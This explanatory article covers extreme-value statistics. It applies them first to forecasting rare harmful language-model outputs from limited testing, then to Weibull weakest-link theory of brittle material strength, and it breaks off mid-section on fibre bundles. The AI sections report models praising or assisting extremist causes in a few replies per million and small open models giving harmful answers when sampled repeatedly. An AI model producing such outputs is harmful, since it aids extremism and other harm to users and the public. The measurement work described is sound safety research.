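# Weakest-link and extreme-value statistics for predicting rare AI model failures

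## Why can a test on thousands of queries miss failures that appear over millions?

Extreme-value statistics is the part of probability theory that deals with the largest or smallest member of a sample rather than its average. Engineers have long used one form of it, Waloddi Weibull's weakest-link theory, to predict how much weaker a large brittle part will be than a small one. Since 2025, AI researchers have applied closely related statistics to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to forecast harmful outputs so rare that tests before release seldom produce one. A developer can test a model on thousands of queries (inputs such as a user's prompt), but users will send it billions.

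Suppose a model gives a bad output to 8 queries in every million. If a developer tests it on 1,000 queries and draws one output for each, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − 0.000008)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.2%, so the test has less than a 1% chance of finding the problem. Over a million queries, the same model produces eight bad outputs on average, and the chance that it produces none is roughly 1 in 3,000.

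A rate of 8 per million is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations, using another model as the grader. It found that GPT-5.2 praised or assisted extremist causes in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies (8 per million). The sample for that model was about 200,000 conversations, two hundred times larger than the test above, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate because it contained roughly two such cases. An exact 95% confidence interval around two cases runs from about 1 to 36 per million.

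### What a clean test proves

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is r, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, which is rounded to 3/n and called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

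For 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures per million queries. The true rate may well be zero, but the test does little to distinguish between rates below the bound. A model that fails 2,000 times per million queries would pass a 1,000-query test about 13% of the time, and one that fails 8 times per million would nearly always pass. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure, all independent and representative of what users will ask.

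In practice, the limit is worse than the rule of three suggests, because somebody has to notice the failure. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. The rule of three would give a limit of about 4 per million. They assumed, more cautiously, that their audit would reliably recognise a new behaviour only once it had occurred ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours at once. That raised the limit to about 29 per million, so a new behaviour at the 8-per-million rate could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate this method can measure. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

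Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests can miss failures even when test and deployment queries come from exactly the same source. They note that typical evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, and this small number is enough to explain the miss. Testers do also miss failures by asking the wrong questions.

### Elicitation probability

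Counting bad outputs loses information because a language model can answer the same query in different ways. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The same query can therefore get a refusal ninety-nine times and harmful instructions the hundredth. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question.

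A single output shows whether the behaviour occurred that time, but not the probability p that the query produces it. A query with p = 0.001 passes a single-output test 999 times in 1,000 on average. When it passes, the test can't distinguish it from a query with p = 0.000000001, even though it is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

Testing one output per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They first took one output per request by always choosing the most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%, so the two models looked about equally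 safe. The researchers then drew 10,000 random outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

An automated judge decided which outputs were harmful, and this kind of count is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. One false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs would by itself put about 63% of the requests on the list. The judge's false alarm rate was probably lower, since a third model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9% under the same procedure, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution.

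The failure rate in the opening example, 8 per million, is the average of p over all the queries that users send. One model with that average might have p = 0.000008 for every query, while another might fail every time on 8 queries in a million and never on the rest. If each user asks once, the two models produce bad outputs equally often. But with the second model, a user who finds a query that always fails can repeat it at will or share it. The average does not distinguish these models, so it is also necessary to describe how p varies across queries.

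### The upper tail

The survival function, S(x), is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds x. Conversely, the tail quantile, Q(n), is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Both definitions work equally well with any score that rises with the elicitation probability.

As an invented example, suppose a developer measures p for 1,000 queries. It exceeds one in a million for 100 of them, one in 10,000 for 10, and 0.002 for only one, which has p = 0.003.

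| n | Tail quantile Q(n) | Survival function at that value | Queries above it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |

If the developer had drawn only one output per query, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 3% at most. The measured probabilities show that risk climbs steeply as queries get rarer, by a factor of 100 between the first row and the second and by a factor of 20 between the second and the third. The table has no row for n = 1,000,000. Jones and colleagues supply such rows by fitting the upper tail of the measured values and extending the fit.

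### The largest of n draws

Why the missing rows matter so much follows from one short derivation. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw is at most x, so that F(x) = 1 − S(x). Now take n independent draws. The largest of them is at most x exactly when every one of them is at most x, and for independent events the probabilities multiply:

P(largest of n draws ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ⁿ

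Angell and colleagues use this formula to compute the chance that the riskiest of n deployment queries exceeds a threshold x, which is 1 − F(x)ⁿ. The rule of three is a special case. If a draw is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then F(0) is one minus the failure rate, and F(0)ⁿ is the probability that a test of n queries finds no failures.

When S(x) is small, F(x)ⁿ = (1 − S(x))ⁿ is very close to e^(−nS(x)), which depends on the distribution only through nS(x), the expected number of queries above x. The largest draw almost certainly stays under x if nS(x) is far below 1, and almost certainly exceeds x if nS(x) is well above 1. The tail quantile Q(n) is defined as the value of x at which nS(x) equals 1, and the largest of n draws has about a 63% chance of exceeding it.

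Setting e^(−nS(x)) to 5% and then to 95% gives a range that contains the largest of n draws with 90% probability. The range runs from the value that 3 queries in n exceed to the value that about 1 in 20n exceeds. For a million queries, that is from the one-in-333,000 level to roughly the one-in-20-million level. A test of 1,000 queries contains, on average, 0.003 queries above the lower end of this range, so it provides almost no direct evidence about the part of the distribution where the largest of the million draws will probably fall.

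Suppose two models, A and B, have the same distribution of elicitation probabilities over the safest 99.9% of queries. The elicitation probability is above 0.5 for one query in 100 million in model A and one in 100,000 in model B.

| | Chance that some query has p above 0.5, among 1,000 queries | The same, among 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 99.995% |

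A thousand queries will very rarely distinguish the two models, because usually neither will show a p above 0.5. A million queries will almost certainly include one that makes model B misbehave more than half the time, but probably none that does the same to model A. The average p, the median p and the shape of the distribution over ordinary queries do not help predict this difference. Any forecast for a million queries made from a thousand therefore has to assume how the tail continues beyond the data, and most of the ways such a forecast can go wrong involve that assumption.

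A million queries is also small compared with current deployment. *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying on 28 October 2026 that the interfaces customers use to call Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the figure a year earlier. The number of calls depends on their typical length, but even at a generous 10,000 tokens per call, this rate comes to about 4.6 billion calls a day.

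In August 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at more than three billion messages a day and expected to reach 700 million weekly users, Samaa TV reported. Its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in Alex Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (2026), so daily messages have very likely grown too. Even at the 2025 volume, a behaviour that appeared in 8 outputs per million would appear about 24,000 times a day. When n, the number of queries, is in the billions, the tail that matters begins around one query in a billion, which is about a million times rarer than a 1,000-query test can reach.

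Weibull's theory of brittle strength uses the same multiplication, but for the smallest value instead of the largest, because a chain holds only if every link holds. The outcome depends on the most extreme flaw in a stressed part, or the most extreme query in a deployment. A larger part is more likely to contain a fatal flaw, just as a longer deployment is more likely to include a query that makes the model fail.

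## How does weakest-link theory predict the strength of brittle materials?

Average strength falls as a body contains more material. Engineers noticed this size effect long before they could calculate it. *Size effects in statistical fracture* (Alava, Nukala and Zapperi, 2009) reports that Leonardo da Vinci tested metal wires of different lengths and found that longer ones carried less weight.

W. S. Chaplin, a professor of civil engineering in Tokyo, calculated the effect in 1880, and his may be the earliest calculation of it. Lieblein rediscovered it in 1953, in *A Historical Note on the Application of the "Weakest-Link" Idea to Tensile Strengths*. Chaplin reasoned that if a one-inch piece of bar has probability q of holding a given load, a bar n inches long holds it with probability qⁿ, because all n pieces must hold. He assumed that the strengths of one-inch pieces follow the normal distribution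 (the bell curve), and solved qⁿ = ½ to find the load that half of the long bars would survive. The results agreed well with his tests on copper wire. For the Niagara suspension bridge, the calculation lowered the safety factor from 3.07 to 2.76.

*The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (Griffith, 1920) explained why one piece is weaker than the next, which Chaplin had not done. Griffith estimated that flawless glass should bear about a million pounds per square inch (psi), or roughly 7,000 megapascals (MPa), but his rods broke at 24,900 psi (172 MPa). He concluded that ordinary glass must contain flaws at least two ten-thousandths of an inch across, about 10,000 times the spacing of its molecules.

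If so, very thin fibres should be stronger, since they have no room for large flaws. Griffith's thinnest fibres bore about 20 times the stress of a rod 300 times as thick. But much thicker fibres were just as strong for a few seconds after he drew them, and then weakened over several hours, so thinness was not the whole explanation.

Griffith argued from the size of flaws, while Chaplin argued from the number of places where a bar could break. In 1926 F. T. Peirce, who studied cotton yarn, built on Griffith's theory to estimate the strength of long specimens from tests on short ones. Weibull, a Swedish engineer, put weakest-link theory into its general form in 1939. *A Bayesian Weakest-Link Framework for Joint Estimation of Material Strength* (He and Wong, 2026) lists timber, ceramics, glass, carbon-fibre composites and concrete among the materials to which engineers have since applied it.

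### A chain of n links

Take a chain of n links whose strengths are independent and follow the same distribution. Let P(σ) be the probability that a single link breaks at or below the stress σ (force per unit area). Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply just as they did for the largest of n draws:

P(chain holds at stress σ) = (1 − P(σ))ⁿ

This is true for any distribution of link strengths. In a long chain, the weakest link usually breaks at a stress where P(σ) is around 1/n. The earlier approximation for small probabilities then applies, so the chain holds with a probability very close to e^(−nP(σ)). The strength of a 1,000-link chain therefore depends on roughly the weakest 0.1% of the link-strength distribution, and the strength of an average link hardly matters.

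To go further, we need to know how P(σ) behaves at low stress. Weibull's theory assumes a power law, P(σ) ≈ (σ/σ₀)^m, where σ₀ is a reference stress and the exponent m is the Weibull modulus. With m = 10, halving the stress makes a link 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely to break. Substituting the power law gives the Weibull distribution:

P(chain breaks at or below σ) = 1 − exp(−n(σ/σ₀)^m)

In this formula, the failure probability depends on the number of links n and the stress σ only through the product nσ^m. If n doubles, σ must fall by a factor of 2^(1/m) to keep the failure probability the same. This holds at every failure probability, so the whole distribution of strengths, including its mean, scales as n^(−1/m).

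Weibull chose the power law for its simplicity and did not derive it from physics. In *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (1951), he wrote the exponent as n times an unspecified function of stress, which had to start at zero and never decrease. A power was the simplest function that met these conditions. He thought it "utterly hopeless to expect a theoretical basis" for the distribution of a property like strength, and recommended keeping a simple function until someone found one that fitted better.

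*Extremes, Loads, and Strengths* (Rootzén, 1987) later set out the assumptions the law requires. The multiplication rule follows if a piece of material is as strong as its weakest part, if the strength distribution of a part depends only on its size, and if separate parts have independent strengths. The power law also requires that strength distributions for different sizes differ only by a shift and a stretch, and that strengths can come arbitrarily close to zero but never fall below it. Only the Weibull distribution satisfies all these conditions.

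### From links to volume

A ceramic bar has flaws rather than links. Rootzén proved that any material satisfying the first three assumptions behaves as if flaws of various strengths were scattered through it at random, with the weakest flaw determining when it breaks. Volume then replaces the number of links. If a bar of volume V contains on average V(σ/σ₀)^m flaws that would break at stress σ, where σ₀ now refers to a unit of volume, the probability that it contains none is exp(−V(σ/σ₀)^m).

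*A general strength distribution function for brittle materials* (1992) gives the failure probability as 1 − e^(−N), where N is the mean number of critical flaws in the specimen. Weibull's law is the special case in which N rises as a power of stress.

The size-effect formula follows directly. For two bodies of the same material under the same kind of load,

mean strength of body 2 / mean strength of body 1 = (V₁/V₂)^(1/m)

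Suppose small ceramic test bars have a mean strength of 400 MPa and a Weibull modulus of 10. A part ten times as long, wide and thick has 1,000 times the volume. Its predicted mean strength is 400 × 1,000^(−1/10), or about 200 MPa. If the true modulus is 8, the prediction falls to about 169 MPa.

| Weibull modulus | Standard deviation of test-bar strengths, as a share of the mean | Mean strength at 10 times the volume | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
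|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 252 MPa | 100 MPa | 25 MPa |
| 8 | 15% | 300 MPa | 169 MPa | 71 MPa |
| 10 | 12% | 318 MPa | 200 MPa | 100 MPa |
| 20 | 6% | 357 MPa | 283 MPa | 200 MPa |

The second column shows why tests on small bars can predict the strength of large parts. The same exponent controls how much strength varies between bars of one size and how much it falls as size increases. An engineer can therefore measure the variation in the laboratory and calculate the size effect without breaking any large parts. This works only if the power law still holds at the low stresses at which large parts fail.

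Stress is rarely uniform in practice, so the usual approach, described by He and Wong, is to divide the part into small elements, each under nearly uniform stress, and multiply their survival probabilities. Each element contributes to the exponent in proportion to its volume times σ^m. With m = 10, material at half the peak stress contributes only 1/1,024 as much as the same volume at the peak.

In a rectangular bar under pure bending, the tension falls steadily from a maximum at one face to zero at the middle, and the other half is in compression. Integrating σ^m over the half in tension gives an "effective volume" of V/(2(m + 1)), which is 1/22 of the bar when m = 10. A bar that breaks at an average peak stress of 400 MPa in bending should therefore break at about 294 MPa when pulled lengthwise, because the whole volume is then at full stress.

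### Estimating the modulus

To estimate m, engineers break a few dozen nominally identical specimens and sort the strengths from lowest to highest. They assign the i-th weakest of n specimens a failure probability P of about (i − ½)/n. For a single specimen size, taking logarithms of the Weibull formula twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = m ln σ + constant

The slope of the line through the plotted strengths is the estimate of m. Another common method, maximum likelihood, is to choose the parameters that make the observed strengths most probable.

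*On estimating the Weibull modulus for a brittle material* (Trustrum and Jayatilaka, 1979) compares such methods by simulating 2,600 samples of each size. It also gives a lower limit on the standard error of any unbiased estimate, m × √(0.608/n), where m is the modulus and n is the number of specimens. For a modulus of 10, this limit is about 1.4 with 30 specimens and 1.1 with 50. Halving the limit takes four times as many specimens.

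In the example of the ceramic bars, testing 30 specimens would estimate the mean strength to within about 2% (one standard error) but the modulus only to within 14%. A range of two standard errors either side of m = 10 is about 7.2 to 12.8, which puts the predicted mean strength at 1,000 times the volume between about 153 and 233 MPa. A sample of this size therefore can't reliably distinguish the 200 MPa prediction from the 169 MPa one.

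The international standard ISO 20501 also recommends at least 30 specimens, according to the testing laboratory RMS Foundation. *Optimization of sample number for Weibull function of brittle materials strength* recommends more than 20, and likewise finds that estimates of the modulus scatter much more than those of the strength scale.

Real measurements show the same imbalance. *Effects of home bleaching agents on hybrid ceramics*, a study of dental materials, reported a characteristic strength (the stress that breaks about 63% of specimens) of 354 MPa for one product, with a 95% confidence interval of 345 to 362. The modulus was 15.5, with an interval of 11.3 to 19.6. Across that interval, the predicted strength at 1,000 times the volume would range from 54% to 70% of the original.

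Small samples can also bias the estimate. In Trustrum and Jayatilaka's simulations, maximum likelihood overestimated the modulus by 16.5% on average with 10 specimens, and by 2.5% with 50. Overestimating the modulus makes large parts look stronger than they are. If the true modulus were 10 but the estimate were 11.65, the predicted strength of the large part would rise from 200 to about 221 MPa. Trustrum and Jayatilaka published correction factors for this bias, but these don't remove the scatter in the estimates.

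The estimate of m also depends on the assumed threshold, a stress below which the material never breaks, and more careful estimation of m does not solve this problem. Weibull's original formula allows for such a threshold. Trustrum and Jayatilaka fitted the formula to the strengths of 32 silicon nitride specimens, which ranged from 137.5 to 192 MPa. With the threshold set to zero, the best estimate of m was 13.9. When they estimated the threshold from the data as well, it was 118.5 MPa and m fell to 4.0.

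Both curves had a mean of 167 MPa and fitted the measurements from the 32 specimens about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. But the stress at which one specimen in a million would fail was about 64 MPa on the first curve and 120 MPa on the second. Trustrum and Jayatilaka recommended setting the threshold to zero, partly because it is the safer choice.

### Where the exponent comes from

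Griffith's theory relates the strength of a brittle body to the length of its cracks, so the distribution of crack lengths should determine the modulus m. Engineers could then derive m from that distribution instead of fitting it to data from broken bars.

When a crack grows, it releases elastic energy stored in the stretched material around it, but creating new surface costs energy. For a crack of length a in a flat plate, the release grows as a² and the cost as a. Beyond a certain length, any further growth releases more energy than it costs, and the crack runs through the material. Alava and colleagues write the stress at which this happens as

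σ = √(2EG/(πa))

where E is the stiffness of the material and G measures the energy needed to create new surface. Strength therefore falls as one over the square root of crack length.

Griffith checked this by cutting cracks into thin glass bulbs and bursting them with internal pressure. A bulb with a crack 0.15 inches long broke at 864 pounds per square inch. From that measurement, the square-root rule predicts 355 for a crack 0.89 inches long, and he measured 366.

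Suppose that, for long cracks, the fraction longer than a is proportional to a^(−k). A crack breaks at or below stress σ if its length is at least some constant divided by σ². The fraction of cracks that long is proportional to (1/σ²)^(−k) = σ^(2k), which is the power law Weibull assumed, with m = 2k.

A modulus of 10 thus means k = 5, so cracks longer than any given length are 32 times as common as cracks longer than twice that length. With a modulus of 20, they are 1,024 times as common. In a material with a high modulus, very long cracks are therefore far rarer than moderately long ones.

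Alava and colleagues credit Freudenthal with the method of deriving strength from the largest of many independent cracks. In *Statistical approach to brittle fracture*, Jayatilaka and Trustrum (1977) extended the analysis to cracks at an angle to the load and related the Weibull modulus to the distribution of flaw sizes.

Engineers can therefore, in principle, inspect the cause of the exponent. They can look for the flaw that started a fracture, examine the material under a microscope, or see whether better processing removes the longest cracks. But the flaws that break large parts are rare, so a small sample may contain none of them. Different kinds of flaw can also have different distributions. The standards body ASTM warns that inclusions (foreign particles in the material) and machining damage each have their own strength parameters, so a modulus measured for one does not apply to the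 other.

The derivation also shows when Weibull's law should fail. If the fraction of cracks longer than a given length falls exponentially with that length, instead of as a power of it, the length of the longest of N cracks increases only in proportion to ln N. Typical strength then falls as 1/√(ln N), much more slowly than the power of volume in Weibull's law. Alava and colleagues call this size effect logarithmic.

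### The extreme value theorem

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest or smallest of many independent draws from the same distribution. As the number of draws grows, we shift and rescale the largest value to keep its distribution from drifting away or collapsing to a point. If that distribution settles into a fixed shape, the shape must belong to the Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull family.

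The upper tail of the original distribution decides which family applies. As before, S(x) is the fraction of draws that exceed x.

| Family | Upper tail | Growth of the largest of n draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | S(x) falls as a power, such as x^(−k) | In proportion to n^(1/k) |
| Gumbel | S(x) falls faster than any power, as in exponential and normal distributions | In proportion to ln n for an exponential tail |
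| Weibull | Values have a finite maximum, and S(x) falls to zero there as a power of the distance to it | Towards the maximum, with a gap proportional to n^(−1/m), where m is the power |

The same theorem covers the smallest of n draws, since the smallest value of x is the largest value of −x with the sign reversed. Strength cannot fall below zero, and the Weibull family applies if the probability that a link is weaker than a given stress falls as a power of that stress near zero. The shrinking gap in the last row is then the size effect.

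The Weibull distribution requires a power-law lower tail, and the evidence for that tail has to come from the flaws or the strengths themselves. Knowing that values can't be negative isn't enough, though *Finite-Size Effects on Return Interval Distributions for Weakest-Link-Scaling Systems* (Hristopulos, Petrakis and Kaniadakis, 2018) argues on that basis that the theorem favours the Weibull distribution for the times between earthquakes. Strengths that depend on exponentially distributed cracks can't be negative either, but their lower tail falls faster than any power of stress as stress approaches zero, so the smallest of many follows the Gumbel family.

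The choice of distribution can matter more than the estimate of m. Suppose again that small test bars average 400 MPa with a standard deviation of about 12%. The table compares Weibull's power law with Chaplin's normal distribution and with exponentially distributed crack lengths. The exponential case assumes about 150 cracks per bar to match the 12% variation.

| Assumption about the test bars | Mean strength at 1,000 times the volume | At 1,000,000 times |
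|---|---|---|
| Weibull's power law, m = 10 | 200 MPa | 100 MPa |
| Normally distributed strengths | 245 MPa | 167 MPa |
| Exponentially distributed crack lengths | 260 MPa | 210 MPa |

All three rows use the same multiplication rule and start from bars with nearly the same mean and variation. Their predictions differ because they assume different lower tails. A few dozen test bars would include few, if any, with strengths in the part of the tail where the assumptions differ. Weibull's law predicts the lowest strengths of the three, so it is the cautious choice for a designer even where it is wrong.

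The extreme-value family also depends on the scale of measurement. If crack lengths have a power-law tail, the longest crack follows the Fréchet family, but the strength of the body, which is inversely proportional to the square root of that length, follows the Weibull family. The logarithm of the strength follows the Gumbel family. On the logarithmic scale, multiplying the number of links by n shifts the distribution down by (ln n)/m without changing its shape. The language-model forecasts also use a logarithmic score.

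The theorem requires independent draws from a single distribution. A limiting shape must also exist, which it doesn't for some distributions. Real cracks can violate independence because each one changes the stress around it. Alava and colleagues point out that nobody had rigorously proved that such interactions stop mattering in large enough bodies.

The theorem also describes a limit and does not guarantee that any particular n is large enough to approach it. *The statistics of brittle fracture of small specimens* (1988) gives an example from materials testing. Weibull's derivation assumes many flaws per specimen, but small specimens may have few, and the number can vary considerably from one to the next, which lowers their apparent modulus.

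Convergence is very slow for some distributions, such as the normal distribution. Its rescaled maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, so a forecaster might treat its upper tail as exponential, meaning that the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line. One draw in 100 from a standard normal distribution exceeds 2.33, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. Extending a straight line through those two points gives a one-in-a-million value of 5.38, but the true value is 4.75. Only about one draw in 27 million exceeds 5.38, so the line overstates the frequency of such draws by a factor of about 27.

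## How well has the size effect held in tests on real materials?

Engineers test Weibull's formula by measuring strength at one specimen size, calculating the strength at another, and then breaking specimens of the second size to check the prediction. In glass and ceramics, the predictions have been within about 10% when the same kind of flaw broke the small and the large specimens. They have been less accurate when the flaws differed or when cracks affected one another.

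### Glass and ceramics

Fused silica, a very pure glass used for laser windows, provides one of the clearer tests. Researchers at the University of Dayton Research Institute broke polished discs 1, 3 and 9 inches across. They pressed a ring against each disc, which put a known area of the opposite face under uniform tension. Klein (2009) analysed the results in *Characteristic strength, Weibull modulus, and failure probability of fused silica glass* and estimated a modulus of about 10 for all the discs. The flaws were at or near the polished surface, so stressed area replaces volume in the size-effect formula. The predictions in this table use that formula with a modulus of 10.

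| Disc diameter | Specimens | Stressed area | Measured mean strength | Predicted from 1-inch discs | Predicted from 3-inch discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 28 | 0.897 cm² | 109 MPa | – | 124 MPa |
| 3 inches | 25 | 6.41 cm² | 102 MPa | 90 MPa | – |
| 9 inches | 23 | 71.2 cm² | 78 MPa | 70 MPa | 80 MPa |

The 9-inch discs have 11 times the area of the 3-inch discs, and the strength prediction between the two sizes is off by only 3%. Predictions from the 1-inch discs are 9% and 12% too low for the two larger sizes. Klein attributed these larger errors to polishing. Laser light scattered back from damage at and below the surface was about 50% stronger in the 1-inch discs than in the other two groups, so the small discs were weaker than their size alone would imply. The researchers gave 11 small discs a finer polish and measured a mean strength of 172 MPa. The polishing explanation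 is plausible, but Klein proposed it to explain a mismatch already in the data, and the scattering measurements did not predict which individual discs would be weak.

Klein also found that sapphire from two suppliers followed the area formula. The moduli were only 3.4 and 4.1, so a tenfold increase in area cuts the strength roughly in half.

For silicon nitride, a strong engineering ceramic, the formula overstated the size effect. Danzer, Supancic and colleagues, in *Biaxial Strength Testing on Mini Specimens*, broke 55 standard bars and found a characteristic strength of 867 MPa and a Weibull modulus of 14.3. Doubling every dimension of a bar multiplies its volume by eight, which should lower the strength to about 750 MPa. The 14 bars they tested at the doubled size had a strength of 809 MPa, with a 90% confidence interval of 784 to 836. Strength fell by 7%, and the formula had predicted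 13 or 14%.

A later comparison suggests that the estimated modulus was at fault. In *Fracture statistics of ceramics*, Danzer, Supancic and colleagues (2007) used tests on 30 standard silicon nitride bars, which gave a modulus of 15, to predict the strength of larger and smaller bars. The measured strengths fell within the prediction's 90% limits but close to the edges, and a modulus of about 20 better fitted the change in strength with size. Danzer and colleagues recommended testing several sizes, since about ten specimens of each size are enough to measure its typical strength.

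The study of mini specimens also covered 315 pieces of alumina, another common ceramic, in 14 shapes and sizes. Characteristic strength rose from 338 MPa in small bars to about 554 MPa in plates 2.6 mm across and 0.3 mm thick. This rise was consistent with Weibull's law and a mean modulus of about 12, as long as the calculation used stressed area rather than volume. Microscopy showed surface grooves at least 10 micrometres deep, which probably started the fractures.

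Even here, size was not the only influence. Two sets of almost identical discs, 3 mm and 2.9 mm thick, had strengths of 348 and 385 MPa. Under the law, with a modulus of 12, their stressed areas would have to differ more than threefold to explain that gap. Small differences between batches can therefore hide a real size effect or be mistaken for one.

### Fibres

Fibres are convenient for testing the size effect because an experimenter can change their length and keep nearly everything else the same. Thomason (2013), in *On the application of Weibull Analysis to experimentally determined single fibre strength*, describes estimating the Weibull modulus either from the scatter of strengths at one length or from the change in mean strength between lengths. If Weibull's law holds, the two estimates should agree.

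The law also implies that the percentage scatter in strength should be the same at every length. *Investigation of tensile strength and dimensional variation of T700 carbon fibres* tested fibres at 4, 20 and 30 mm and found that strength varied much more among short fibres than long ones, and that the standard Weibull distribution described the data poorly. But stiffness also varied more among the short fibres. Flaws should have little effect on stiffness, so measurement error may explain part of the result.

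*Weibull parameters determined from a comprehensive dataset of tensile testing* (Kumar, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for about 1,200 single carbon fibres at eight lengths from 20 to 80 mm. With about 150 fibres per length, the standard error of the Weibull modulus is at least about 6%, compared with at least 14% for 30 specimens. However, the lengths span only a factor of four, so the data are better for testing the shape of the distribution than for testing extrapolation over a wide range of lengths.

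Undamaged glass fibre has almost no size effect. Katz reports in *Atomistics of Tensile Failure in Fused Silica* that the fibre's strength varies by far less than 1%. Even a scatter of 1% would correspond to a Weibull modulus of about 128, and making such a fibre 1,000 times longer would weaken it by only about 5%.

Katz finds it surprising that Griffith's fibres became steadily stronger as they became thinner. Physicists today would expect each fibre to be either undamaged and very strong or damaged and weak. Thin fibres should escape damage more often, but an undamaged thin fibre should be no stronger than an undamaged thick one. Katz suggests that Griffith's use of aged fibres may partly explain why his results differ from this expectation.

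### Two kinds of flaw

When a material contains two populations of flaws, the one with the lower modulus has more widely scattered strengths, so it includes more of the very weak flaws that break large parts. Small specimens may break almost entirely from flaws in the other population, and the modulus measured from them is then the wrong one for extrapolating to large parts. A developer who tests a language model on a small set of queries could make the same mistake if the set missed one of the ways the model fails.

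Wereszczak, Kirkland and colleagues (2008), in *C-Sphere Strength-Size Scaling in a Bearing-Grade Silicon Nitride*, tested bearing balls 12.7 and 25.4 mm across and found that strength did not scale with size as predicted. Microscopy showed two types of flaw in balls of both sizes. One type was always associated with low strength, and it broke a significantly higher proportion of the large balls than of the small ones.

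In boron carbide, the graph of strength against stressed area bends where the cause of failure changes from one flaw population to the other. *Size scaling of tensile failure stress in boron carbide* reports that machining damage determined strength when the stressed area was larger than about 1 mm², and flaws in the material's grain structure determined it below 0.1 mm². The study used a different test method on each side of the bend, which may have contributed to it.

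A calculated example in *Fracture statistics of ceramics* gives an estimate of the error. Danzer and colleagues gave flaws inside the material a modulus of 15 and surface flaws a modulus of 7, and made both equally common in a standard bar at a reference stress. If the bar's effective volume grew from 7.5 to 10,000 mm³ and only the internal flaws mattered, its characteristic strength would be 62% of the reference stress. With the surface flaws included it is 50%, so an engineer who knew only about the internal flaws would overestimate the strength by almost a quarter.

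The modulus can also change when there is only one population of flaws. In some ceramics, resistance to fracture increases as a crack grows. Danzer and colleagues calculated that this could raise the apparent modulus from 15 to 31 over the range that 30 specimens can cover. They thought the lower scatter would hold over realistic part sizes and be useful for design, but the calculated modulus returned to 15 for much larger volumes.

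### Is there a stress below which nothing breaks?

Trustrum and Jayatilaka's 32 silicon nitride specimens were too few to determine whether the material had a threshold stress, and simulations show why samples of that size are seldom enough. Danzer and colleagues drew 150 samples of 30 strengths each from a Weibull distribution with no threshold. Only 25–35% of the samples closely resembled that distribution. Another 10–20% looked as though the material had a threshold, and 20–30% looked as though it had two kinds of flaw. An experimenter would need several thousand specimens to distinguish the possible distributions reliably.

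A real threshold is physically possible, because if manufacturing leaves the surface of a part in compression, a load has to overcome that compression before it can open a surface crack. But Danzer and colleagues judge that the formula without a threshold matches the behaviour of ceramics better. BSI's *Fine ceramics (advanced ceramics, advanced technical ceramics). Weibull statistics for strength data*, a British edition of a testing standard, allows only the formula without a threshold. Thomason describes using that formula as common practice for brittle fibres too.

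### Very small specimens

Weibull's law has no upper limit on strength, so strength should keep rising as specimens get smaller. In the mini-specimen tests, silicon nitride and zirconia followed the law down to an effective volume of about 0.01 mm³. Below that, their strength stopped rising.

Danzer and colleagues offered the explanation that small specimens break at high stresses, where even tiny flaws matter. If flaw sizes follow a power law, tiny flaws are so numerous that they lie close together and can join up under load. The researchers called their results a first experimental hint of this limit. The smallest silicon nitride plates came in sets of only 10 or 11. The zirconia sets were larger, but nobody had yet examined the plates' fracture surfaces, and the researchers excluded one set of 30 plates because many were scratched.

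An engineer who measured strength on such tiny specimens would underestimate the strength of larger parts, provided the modulus was right, which is a safe error. A specimen can also be too small compared with its flaws for the theory to apply. In ASTM's example, pores 50 micrometres across count as flaws scattered through the volume of a bar at least 5 mm thick, but in a bar 100 micrometres thick, a single pore would span half the thickness.

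### Cracks that interact or share load

A rope is an exception to weakest-link theory because it can still carry a load after some of its strands have snapped. Physicists study this behaviour with fibre-bundle models, in which the load from a broken fibre passes to the others.

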